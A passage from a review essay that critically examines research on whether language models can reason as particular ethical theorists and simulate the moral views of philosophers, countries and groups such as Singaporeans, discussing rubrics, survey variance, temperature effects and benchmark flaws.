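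Good reasoning is still some evidence about verdicts, at least if the reasoning determines the verdict. In another experiment, Chiu and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning trace with a philosopher's argument for the opposite choice, and the model changed its choice in about 81% of cases. When the argument supported the original choice, the model changed it in only 2%. A model that reasons through a case as a Kantian is thus fairly likely to reach the verdict that reasoning supports.

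### Whether the marks are too low

Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that scores like this 77 understate what models can do, partly because of the task and partly because of the rubrics. Their evidence comes from the theory-neutral dilemmas, but the rubrics for the five theories follow much the same instructions, so the criticism of the rubrics may apply to them too.

The specialists wrote rubrics but the models wrote essays, and an essay that pursues one line of argument will naturally leave out points its author knows. When Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics instead, those from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained 84% to 89% of what was in the specialists' rubrics. The models' essays on the same 100 dilemmas had scored 68 to 72.

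Zhu and Lazar also found the human criteria harder to satisfy than they should be. They paired human criteria with model-written ones that made a similar point, and graded the same responses against both. The responses met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the model-written ones. Many human criteria combined several demands in one sentence or required the point to be made in a particular way, although the specialists were told to write criteria that most good responses would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

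The rise is less impressive than it looks, because more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It seems more likely that the new criteria are so broad that nearly any competent essay meets them than that the two models are almost equally good at moral analysis. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that a rubric of this kind can't establish whether the recommendation follows from the considerations.

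A result from MoReBench better supports their complaint. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side of a dilemma, Chiu and colleagues asked different philosophers to write the best short essays they could for opposite conclusions. The essays averaged 53 for one side and 55 for the other, while the models' answers to the theory-neutral dilemmas averaged 72. The comparison is rough, because the philosophers wrote only about 500 words each and covered 30 dilemmas. But if trained philosophers score only a little over 50, 100 is not a realistic ceiling for humans, and a model that scores 77 as a Kantian may already be doing better than a Kantian would on the same test.

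None of this shows that the models are good at reasoning as Kantians in particular. Zhu and Lazar's remedy would also be awkward to apply to theory rubrics, because they want criteria that don't depend on one line of argument, and a Kantian analysis differs from a general discussion of ethics by following one. If someone rewrote the Kantian rubric until most good essays passed it, a good utilitarian essay might pass too.

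### Verdicts under a theory prompt

A test of verdicts needs cases where the theory's verdict clearly differs from the model's default, such as the surgeon and footbridge cases for act utilitarianism. The reasoning models in Himmelreich's study gave the utilitarian answer to the footbridge case more often than GPT-4o did, but they often refused to answer or said no, so a prompt to apply the theory could still change many of their answers. Few researchers have run such tests. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that few examined whether a model can be guided towards different ethical theories.

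DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tried theory prompts on more everyday decisions. They wrote ten scenarios in which following a rule exactly might be foolish, and varied how far each case departed from the rule. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the Americans shown this version, 92.3% chose to buy the flour. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused most exceptions of this kind, however small.

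DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then told four of the models to decide by deontology, virtue ethics or consequentialism, which judges acts by their results and whose best-known form is utilitarianism. The explanations changed to suit the theory, but the decisions mostly didn't. When told to be a consequentialist, GPT-4o refused to buy the flour because overspending might upset the friend and damage trust. When told to be a virtue ethicist, it refused because buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity. Under the virtue ethics prompt, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout differed significantly from people in every comparison, GPT-4o in all but two and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all but eight. However, the models were generally a little more flexible with the virtue ethics prompt than without it.

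The standard here is what ordinary people would do, which isn't always what the theory implies. A deontologist could reasonably think that a friend's explicit instruction settles the matter, so strictness under the deontology prompt may not be an error. Under the consequentialism prompt it almost certainly is, because few friends would rather have no birthday cake than pay another cent. GPT-4o justified its answer by assuming an unusually touchy friend, which suggests that it can produce a consequentialist argument but fits the facts to the verdict it would have given anyway. Ding and colleagues' trolley results raise the same suspicion, because explanations under the deontology prompt often contradicted the choice.

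A model simulating a theory should also give the same verdict when only the wording of a case changes. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested this in *Incoherent by Design?* with four scenarios and three small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each scenario, they wrote three versions of the question in each of three vocabularies: deontological, utilitarian and virtue-based. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked each set of three answers for conflicts.

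The paper reports contradictions in up to 78% of pairs. That figure is seven of nine pairs, all from one scenario with deontological wording, in which someone lies to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. Across all scenarios and theories, the paper's tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even the lower figure includes conflicts that most readers wouldn't call conflicts. In the worked example about the mother, Llama answered both times that honesty and compassion were at odds and that the verdict depended on further conditions. In one answer these were motives and consequences, and in the other it was how honesty weighed against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions aren't identical, but Llama seems to have given the same evasive answer twice.

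In another example, a model is penalised for doing what a utilitarian should. The scenario involves dividing a library budget between busy branches and small ones. In one version, money for small rural branches does more good than money for the city, while in the other, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. Llama firmly supported the small branches in the first version but allowed in the second that favouring the busy ones might be justified. The two versions give different facts about the consequences, so a consistent utilitarian should respond to them differently.

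The questions in *Incoherent by Design?* never name a theory or tell the model to adopt one, so the paper tests how easily loaded wording sways small models, and only indirectly tests simulation. The practical lesson for writing a theory prompt is to describe the case neutrally and state the relevant facts, so that the model doesn't infer them from the phrasing.

### Changing theory on the way to a verdict

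A model that starts with duties and ends by adding up benefits is no longer simulating a Kantian. Models often make this shift when they haven't been assigned a theory. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Samway and colleagues (2025) that tested more than 50 models on 640 variants of the trolley problem. The models relied more on duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering and more on consequences in the explanations they gave afterwards. A prompt that asks for a yes or no first and an explanation second, as many theory prompts do, may therefore give a misleading picture of how the model reached its verdict.

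Huang and colleagues measured which ethical theories models draw on at each step of their reasoning. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B 1,200 short moral questions, a third of them from ETHICS, and had the models answer in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, GPT-OSS-120B divided 100 points among the five theories in MoReBench-Theory according to how much the step drew on each. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next in 55% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. About one chain of reasoning in six kept the same leading theory throughout.

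The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so many of the switches may be small shifts of emphasis. The instruction to consider multiple perspectives probably also encouraged switching, and all three models became more utilitarian at that step. Three annotators judged nearly all the switches they examined to be justified. They rated reasoning that switched theories as coherent as reasoning that didn't, at about 81 out of 100, though Huang and colleagues admit that their rating form may have been too coarse to detect a difference.

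Switching between theories may matter more when somebody argues back. Huang and colleagues challenged 40 of the answers from Llama and Qwen with persuasive replies. When the reply appealed to consequences, the models revised their position in 80% of cases where their reasoning had switched theories and 40% of cases where it had stayed with one. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 answers, but a model would simulate a Kantian poorly if it gave way to the first appeal to consequences.

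In one experiment, Huang and colleagues had six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, answer 100 questions, either freely or using each of the five theories as assigned. With step-by-step reasoning, the models matched the benchmarks' answer keys 60.8% of the time when they could mix theories and 53.4% when they had to use only one. Without step-by-step reasoning, the averages were almost the same, at 53.8% and 54.0% respectively.

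Huang and colleagues conclude that models reason better when they can combine theories. The lower score with an assigned theory could equally be a sign of faithful simulation. The answer keys record common moral opinion, and a model that faithfully applied Gauthier's contractarianism or Bentham's utilitarianism should disagree with it fairly often. The lower score suggests that assigning a theory changed some of the verdicts, which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues mostly did not see. But it can't show whether the new verdicts are the ones the theories imply, because it is an average over five theories, marked against a key that isn't based on any of them.

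## How closely do simulated philosophers match real ones?

Professional philosophers are one of the few communities whose ethical theories and verdicts are both on record, so researchers can compare a simulated consequentialist with real ones as well as with the definition of consequentialism.

### What real philosophers think

The real philosophers' views come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The survey has 100 questions, on topics from the existence of God to the ethics of eating meat. Everyone received the same 40 questions and at least ten of the other 60. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, lean against it, reject it, or give another answer, such as "undecided". Four in five said they belonged to the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking universities,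 so the survey represents that tradition better than it represents philosophy worldwide.

No ethical theory had majority support. Among respondents, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. About 15% endorsed a combination. Contractualism was not an option.

The philosophers agreed more about cases. According to PhilPeople, the online directory of philosophers that publishes the results, 63% would divert the trolley and 13% would not. In the footbridge case, 22% would push the man and 56% would not. Most of the rest said they were undecided, or that the question was unclear or had no right answer.

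A philosopher's theory is only a rough guide to these verdicts. The correlation between accepting consequentialism and pushing the man was 0.42, one of the stronger links in the survey. PhilPeople gives the numbers behind it:

| | Would push | Would not endorse pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Favours consequentialism | 230 | 252 |
| Does not favour it | 115 | 730 |

Only 48% of the consequentialists would push, although pushing is the textbook verdict of their theory. A third of the people who would push weren't consequentialists. A model that always pushed when told to answer as a consequentialist philosopher would match the simplest version of the theory but misrepresent roughly half of the people who hold it.

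Background predicts a philosopher's verdict even less well. Among respondents who took a side on the footbridge case, 24% of specialists in normative ethics (the study of what makes acts right) would push the man, compared with 29% of everyone else. The order of the questions made a bigger difference. Among those who wouldn't push the man, 84% would divert the trolley if they had seen the trolley case first, compared with 67% if they had seen the footbridge case first.

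### Simulating 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt tested whether language models reproduce this kind of disagreement. The survey's organisers keep individual answers private by default, so Shi and Haupt used data from 277 philosophers who list some of their views on their public PhilPeople profiles. About 74% of these philosophers were North American, compared with 50% in the full survey.

The persona prompt gave the philosopher's university, where and when they earned their doctorate, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight areas of interest. It left out their name and all their philosophical views. The model then received one survey question at a time and chose from the same kinds of answers as the humans. Shi and Haupt converted each answer to a number from 0 ("reject") to 1 ("accept"), in steps of 0.25.

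They ran six models, all since superseded, and a version of one of them that they had trained further.

| Source of answers | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and view | Share of answers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 70% |
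| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 49% |

A variance of 0.062 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25, or one step on the scale. The models' standard deviations were between 0.16 and 0.21. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. Mistral chose "agnostic" more than half the time, and Qwen chose "lean towards" more than half the time, so some of the missing disagreement comes from overusing one part of the scale. Using a stronger model didn't increase the disagreement, since GPT-5.1 had the lowest variance of all.

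The models also tied philosophers' views too closely to their specialisms. GPT-5.1's strongest link, at 0.93, was between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, that a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. In all seven sets of simulated answers, specialists in ancient philosophy were far more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, the kind of reasoning that guides action. The difference averaged 69 percentage points, compared with 2 points among the 277 real philosophers.

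### How much of this is due to the method?

Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model always gives the answer it considers likeliest. Philosophers with the same background therefore all get the same answer. The effect on the variance is easiest to see by splitting it in two:

variance of all answers = variance between backgrounds + average variance within a background.

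Temperature 0 sets the second part to zero. Among real philosophers, this part is much larger than the first, because people with similar training disagree about most things.

In the survey, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion who took a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. A model that estimated both percentages correctly but always gave the most likely answer, as it would at temperature 0, would make every specialist a theist and everyone else an atheist. Disagreement within each group would disappear, and the correlation between specialism and belief would rise to 1. Temperature 0 can therefore produce both of Shi and Haupt's main findings, low variance and exaggerated correlations between specialism and views, even when the model's estimates are accurate.

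Any method that predicts individuals from little information also normally loses some variance. In their Taiwanese election data, Ku and colleagues found this loss with both language models and statistical models trained on real answers. The language models' answers varied more realistically than the statistical models' but were less accurate.

A higher temperature might not fix the problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on artificial sets of options with known probabilities. The models could state the probabilities, but their answers over repeated runs did not follow them. If this holds for philosophers too, asking a model what percentage of ethicists would push the man would work better than asking it to play one ethicist after another.

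Temperature can't explain every error, however. A model that gives the likeliest answer should not link a specialism to a view that few of its specialists hold. Yet models linked philosophers of biology to the biological view of personal identity. Only 19% of philosophers in the survey supported that view, and Shi and Haupt found no sign that philosophers of biology favour it. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also linked specialists in logic to logicism, the view that mathematics is part of logic, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.89, though only 12% of respondents favoured it. The models seem to be associating words, "biology" with "biological" and "logic" with "logicism", and these errors are the best evidence in the paper that they caricature philosophers.

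### Problems with the human benchmark

The comparison with real philosophers is less reliable than the table suggests. The 277 profiles contain 5,281 answers, about 19 per philosopher, so 81% of the possible answers are missing. Each question has about 53 answers on average, and Shi and Haupt calculated some 9,000 correlations between backgrounds and views. With so few answers and so many correlations, the strongest correlation would be around 0.5 by chance alone, so the human figure of 0.57 is weak evidence of a real link. The models gave more answers, which lowers the maximum expected by chance to roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so chance does not explain their figures of 0.66 to 0.93.

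Shi and Haupt use the full survey as a steadier benchmark and report that its strongest correlation is 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and one view about what exists. But the survey's published tables contain stronger ones. Specialising in philosophy of religion has a correlation of 0.40 with belief in God and 0.48 with the belief that design explains why the universe is suited to life. The models' correlations are still higher, but by a factor of about two at most, not three.

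The correction also changes one of Shi and Haupt's examples. Specializing in philosophy of religion correlates with theism at 0.40 among real philosophers and at 0.88 among those GPT-5.1 simulated. They count the 0.88 as a match with the human pattern because so many specialists are theists, but a correlation that high means that the model made nearly all the specialists theists and almost nobody else.

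The finding about Aristotelians has similar weaknesses. Fewer than five of the specialists in ancient philosophy answered the question, so the 2-point difference in the human sample is almost meaningless. Shi and Haupt give 26 points for the full survey, but they seem to have misread a published correlation of 0.26. If a tenth of the respondents were specialists, a correlation of that size would imply a difference of about 40 points. The models' 69-point difference would then exaggerate a real and fairly large tendency.

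Exaggerated specialisms also don't explain the low variance, because overall variance goes up if a model makes specialists differ more from everyone else. The model loses the disagreement among the specialists. A draft of the paper said that specialist effects partly drove the collapse in variance, but the revised version of April 2026 says only that the two are associated, which is all the data support.

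It is also unclear why some of the models' answers are missing. Shi and Haupt attribute the gaps to refusals and unreadable answers in one place and to unreadable answers alone in another. They also report that every answer from the three commercial models was readable, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no usable answer for 64% of the combinations of philosopher and question. If the missing answers differ from the others, the variances in the table could be too high or too low.

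### Do the models know which views go together?

Shi and Haupt also compared how answers to different questions correlate among real and simulated philosophers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions that account for the most variation. The six largest dimensions accounted for 22% of the variation among the 277 real philosophers and 28% to 34% in the simulations. Shi and Haupt conclude that simulated philosophers disagree along fewer dimensions than real ones.

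The full survey doesn't clearly support this. Its two largest dimensions accounted for 21% of the variation and four others for at least 2% each, so the six together accounted for at least 29%, which is within the models' range. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey's organisers filled in missing answers statistically, which may have raised their figure, while Shi and Haupt left the gaps. The dimensions also differ between the full survey and the sample of 277 philosophers. In the full survey, the largest one contrasts realists, especially about morality, with their opponents. In the sample, it has most to do with whether contradictions can be true and whether philosophy makes progress. Since a small sample of real philosophers doesn't reproduce the full survey's structure, it is hardly a fault in a simulation that it doesn't match the sample's.

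Shi and Haupt checked whether the same pairs of questions correlated in the simulations as in the human data, and the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.16. It is probably this low because few philosophers answered both questions in a pair. If they chose independently which questions to answer, only about ten of the 277 would have answered any given pair. The true number must be higher, since some people answer far more questions than others, but many of the human correlations will still be mostly noise. Even a perfect simulation might not score very high on this test.

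### Where the errors are largest

Shi and Haupt measured how far simulated answers were from the real philosophers' answers using root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large differences. An error of 1 would mean that every simulated answer accepted what the philosopher rejected or rejected what the philosopher accepted.

| Field | Average error |
|---|---|
| Philosophy of science | 0.193 |
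| Ethics and moral philosophy | 0.234 |
| Political and social philosophy | 0.253 |
| Applied ethics | 0.265 |
| Logic | 0.266 |
| Philosophy of religion | 0.368 |

Models did worst on the question of whether one would choose to be immortal (0.485). The five worst questions also included capitalism versus socialism (0.444) and capital punishment (0.402). Shi and Haupt suggest that models do well where philosophers agree and badly where answers depend on personal conviction.

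The models predict individual philosophers' answers about as well as someone who ignores the profiles and guesses the average human answer for everyone. Over all 100 questions, the models' error is about 0.24, while guessing the average would give at most 0.25. On the question of which argument for God's existence is strongest, the human variance was 0.17, so guessing the average would give an error of √0.17, or 0.41, and the models' error was 0.45. The ranking of fields therefore mainly reflects how much philosophers disagree about them.

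The models may even do worse. A separate breakdown by model puts their average error in applied ethics at 0.37, not 0.265, with errors ranging from 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.54 for Llama. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

### Training a model on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred answer was a real philosopher's position and the other was its opposite. They used 3,434 pairs based on the positions of 226 philosophers.

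The training made the overall mix of strong and weak correlations between questions much more like the human mix, reducing the mismatch by 60%. But the model barely improved at predicting which questions correlate, with its agreement with the human data rising from 0.064 to 0.083.

After training, the model's answers were less diverse. The variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. It also gave more agnostic answers, which may be why its error in applied ethics fell from 0.54 to 0.25, since an answer in the middle of the scale is never off by more than 0.5. Training greatly reduced the error, but it also made the simulated philosophers less like a community that disagrees.

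Shi and Haupt offer several explanations, including too few examples and a method that trains the model to find one correct position. Another possible explanation is that the training examples came from the survey's 2009 edition and did not include the respondents' backgrounds. Llama could learn from them which views are common but not who holds them. At temperature 0, a model that has learned only which view is most common will assign that view to everyone.

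### Physicists and philosophers of science

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) reports a more optimistic result from the philosophy of science. The researchers simulated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey on scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. The main rival view here is instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction. Participants rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). The main simulation used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released before the survey results came out, so the model could not have memorised them.

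The simulated average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, typically differing by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Newer models did no better on the physicists, with gaps of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the simulated views closely resemble the human ones. But two random samples of 384 real physicists would differ by only about 3 points on average, even if their ratings were as spread out as the scale allows. The gap was nearly 25 points on one statement, that general relativity is a useful tool and not a revelation of nature's underlying order.

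As in Shi and Haupt's study, the simulated answers varied too little. The standard deviation was about 15 points larger for real physicists than for simulated ones, and 12 points larger for real philosophers. The simulated ratings formed a bell shape around a moderate value. Human ratings were either spread across the whole scale or, about twice as often, clustered at one end, because many people thought the statement completely right or completely wrong.

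Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the machines more coherent, and suggest, as a provocation, that this might make them the better philosophers. Their measure is

coherence = 50 − (standard deviation of one respondent's ratings of the realist and instrumentalist statements).

The consistency score is based on the idea that a committed realist will rate all the realist statements alike, but somebody who answered 50 to every statement would get the maximum score without having any view. Since the simulated ratings cluster around moderate values, the models' advantage of 7.7 points over physicists and 5.0 over philosophers may come from avoiding extreme ratings rather than from consistency. The models also rated all 30 statements in a single reply, which makes it easier to keep the answers consistent.

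### Does it help to state the person's position?

Unlike Shi and Haupt's prompts, the prompts for the simulated philosophers of science gave each philosopher's declared position, such as structural realism, which holds that science gets the mathematical structure of the world right but not necessarily its contents. There are two reasons to doubt that this advantage explains the better match.

The prompts for the simulated physicists gave details such as their field, years of experience and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, but no philosophical position. Their averages were still slightly closer to the human ones than the simulated philosophers' were. The philosophers' largest gap, 21 points, was on the statement that expresses structural realism, where a declared position should have been most useful.

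The match probably looks better in Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's study because they emphasise averages, while Shi and Haupt emphasise variance and correlations. The two studies agree on variance, and both find little resemblance between individual people and their simulated counterparts. In Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's study, simulated philosophers with the same position gave different answers. These differences were probably random, because the sample prompt for a philosopher contains only the position's label, though Pizzochero and Dellaferrera take them as a sign that the model responds to more than the label.

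A declared position may still be useful, because physicists and philosophers are different populations and a position should mainly help predict individual answers rather than the average. A direct test would simulate the same philosophers with and without their positions and compare the errors for each person. In ethics, the test would also have to check whether the model exaggerates how consistently people follow their positions. Knowing that someone is a consequentialist helps predict their answer to the footbridge case, but the model should predict the standard consequentialist answer only about half the time.

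### Imitating one philosopher

A model can learn far more about a philosopher who has published a great deal. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Dennett cooperated with the project. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, including whether a robot could ever have beliefs, and collected four answers from the model to each question without picking out the best.

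Researchers asked 25 experts on Daniel Dennett's work to pick out his answer to each of ten questions from a set of five, the other four written by a language model. The experts chose correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one particular answer from the model more often than Dennett's. Some 300 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary research participants could barely tell the model's answers from a real philosopher's.

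The experts chose Dennett's real answer 51% of the time and each of GPT-3's four answers about 12% of the time on average, so it would be wrong to say that the model passed for Dennett half the time. A current model would presumably be much harder to distinguish from Dennett than GPT-3 was.

The experiment also tested whether the answers sounded like Dennett, which is different from whether he agreed with them. An expert could reject an answer that stated his view correctly because its style was clumsy, or accept a fluent one that misstated his view. Dennett himself thought that most of the machine's answers were pretty good and that he could endorse a few of the best as they stood, but that others were nonsense or got his views wrong. A reader without his knowledge could not have reliably told which were which.

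## How well do models give the moral judgements of cultures, religions and political groups?

Researchers can check simulations of countries, religions and political groups against surveys of their members. The evidence is strongest for countries because they have been surveyed most extensively.

### Countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave a language model questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls (*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*). Its default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards opinion there, but the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes. Translating the questions into a country's language did not reliably bring the answers closer to opinion in that country.

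Models' default answers still lean towards the West. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places models on a cultural map based on the World Values Survey, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Models told to answer as a "typical person" fall among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming another country moves them towards it, but not far enough, and their answers vary much less than those of the people who live there.

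Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared several ways of indicating a country in a prompt. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. One prompt gave only the question, in the local language. The others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance between the models' answers and the real survey answers, compared with the models' default answers in English. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.31 to 0.37 for the default answers.

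| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona from the country | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language made little difference, and it moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of local speakers. Naming the country usually brought the answers closer. Forecasts worked best for every model except Claude, but they reduced GPT-5.4's distance by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's results leave out many questions because it often refused to answer, especially in Arabic.

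Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because each comparison sets a single answer against a whole population. The study collected 21,008 answers, one per model, prompt, country and question. On rating scales it uses the earth mover's distance, which is zero only if everyone in the country gave the same answer as the model. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, every possible model answer scores 0.5. The test can show whether a model's answer is near the middle of a country's opinions, but not whether the model can predict how much people there disagree.

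Forecasting helped most for Jordan with three of the four models, and it also helped a good deal for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. It helped little for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's forecasts were worse than its default answers. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the default answers needed less correction for the English-speaking countries, and that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than subtle ones. The larger improvement for Jordan doesn't mean that models understand Jordanians better than Britons.

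The results by topic fit that explanation. Models improved most on religion, where GPT-5.4 correctly placed the Arab countries well above the world average for religiosity and China well below it. They did worst on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. On morality and worldview, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.076, close to its overall average.

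A model built for a particular region isn't necessarily better at simulating opinion there. When models forecast answers for the three Arab countries, those from Jais, a small model made for Arabic, moved slightly away from real opinion, while those from all four general-purpose models moved closer.

### How much people in a country disagree

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested whether models reproduce disagreement within countries. Eleven models answered as real World Values Survey participants from 12 countries. Each persona was about 60 words long and gave the person's age, sex and country, as well as their religion, their trust in others and their position on the two axes of the cultural map. The six test questions included how justifiable homosexuality is and how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife.

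Guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time. GPT-4o was right 52.8% of the time, and the other ten models did worse. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly found, using a value survey from 63 countries, that the models' apparent skill at predicting individuals disappeared when their predictions were compared with ones based on demographic details alone.

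The models' errors were about as large in Western countries as elsewhere, but their answers reproduced much less of the variation in human answers outside the West. The standard deviation of the open model Tulu 3 70B's answers was 83% of the human figure in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and 45% in Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Every other post-trained model except a small Qwen model showed a gap of at least 20 percentage points. The Llama model that Tulu was made from showed no gap before post-training.

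The Western figures may be less impressive than they look. Ziaei ran the models at temperature 0, so each persona got a single best guess, and estimates that ideal guesses from these personas would show only about 31% of the spread in people's real answers. If a model's guesses vary far more than that, it probably overstates how much the persona details predict people's answers.

Losing the variation in people's answers matters most when a minority's opinion disappears entirely. GPT-4o simulated every respondent in every country as saying that wife-beating is never justifiable. That was the most common answer worldwide, but Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Someone who used this simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would wrongly conclude that nobody needed persuading.

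*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) found that three models reproduced between 40% and 56% of the spread in human answers to survey questions in Turkey. Özkan also had a model choose a reaction to each of several scenarios on behalf of 40 Turkish respondents, one at a time. On average, 69% of the choices for a scenario went to a single option. When the same model directly estimated how the population would divide, it gave the leading option only 36%. The two estimates can't both be right, but no real answers exist to settle which is better.

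### A closer look at Singapore

Lam and colleagues published results for each of their 19 ethical questions, which show where GPT-5.4 misjudges Singaporeans' moral views. On average, the simulated mean was about a third of a standard deviation from the real one. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the questions (10 means always justifiable), with standard deviations in brackets.

| Is it justifiable? | Real Singaporeans | Simulated Singaporeans |
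|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 4.14 (2.86) | 6.02 (1.24) |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 (2.99) | 5.05 (2.08) |
| Abortion | 3.22 (2.70) | 3.80 (1.09) |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 (3.17) | 4.34 (1.18) |
| Death penalty | 4.70 (2.99) | 5.39 (0.64) |
| Parents beating children | 3.33 (2.48) | 2.94 (0.48) |
| Suicide | 2.42 (2.26) | 1.77 (0.42) |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 (2.20) | 1.00 (0.00) |

The simulated Singaporeans were more permissive than real ones on every question about sex or marriage, and stricter on every question about dishonesty or violence. Some of the strictness arises because the simulated answers varied too little. Real Singaporeans rated theft 1.33 on average, so at least two-thirds of them gave it the lowest possible rating. A model that gives every simulated person the most common answer will therefore average below 1.33. This explanation is less convincing for divorce, where the simulated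 rating was nearly two points too high. On that question, GPT-5.4 seems to have overestimated how liberal Singaporeans are.

On seven of the 19 questions, including those on theft, bribery and terrorism, all the simulated people gave the same answer. Their disagreement was most realistic on homosexuality, where the standard deviation of their answers was 70% of the human figure. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model identifies homosexuality as Singapore's one current moral controversy. But real Singaporeans disagreed even more about euthanasia and just as much about the death penalty, and on those questions the simulated standard deviations were 37% and 21% of the human figures.

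Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used the same survey to find out which groups of Singaporeans language models match best. For each group, such as Malays aged 35 to 44, models predicted the most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time, and seven small open models averaged 45.0%.

The small models did best for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. They predicted 48.9% of the most common answers among Chinese people aged 16 to 24, but only 38.1% among Malays aged 35 to 44. Chance may explain some of this difference, since only 41 Malays in that age group took the survey. With so few people, the most common answer on a ten-point scale can easily be an accident that no model could predict. But small samples can't explain why the models did worse for older people. They scored only 45% for Chinese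 people aged 55 to 64 and for those aged 65 or over, although each of these groups had more than 300 members and the youngest Chinese group had 113.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models predict moral judgements in particular. Singapore's groups differed most about religion, but they usually had the same most common answer to ethical questions. A model could therefore do quite well on the ethical questions without knowing anything about the groups.

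### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

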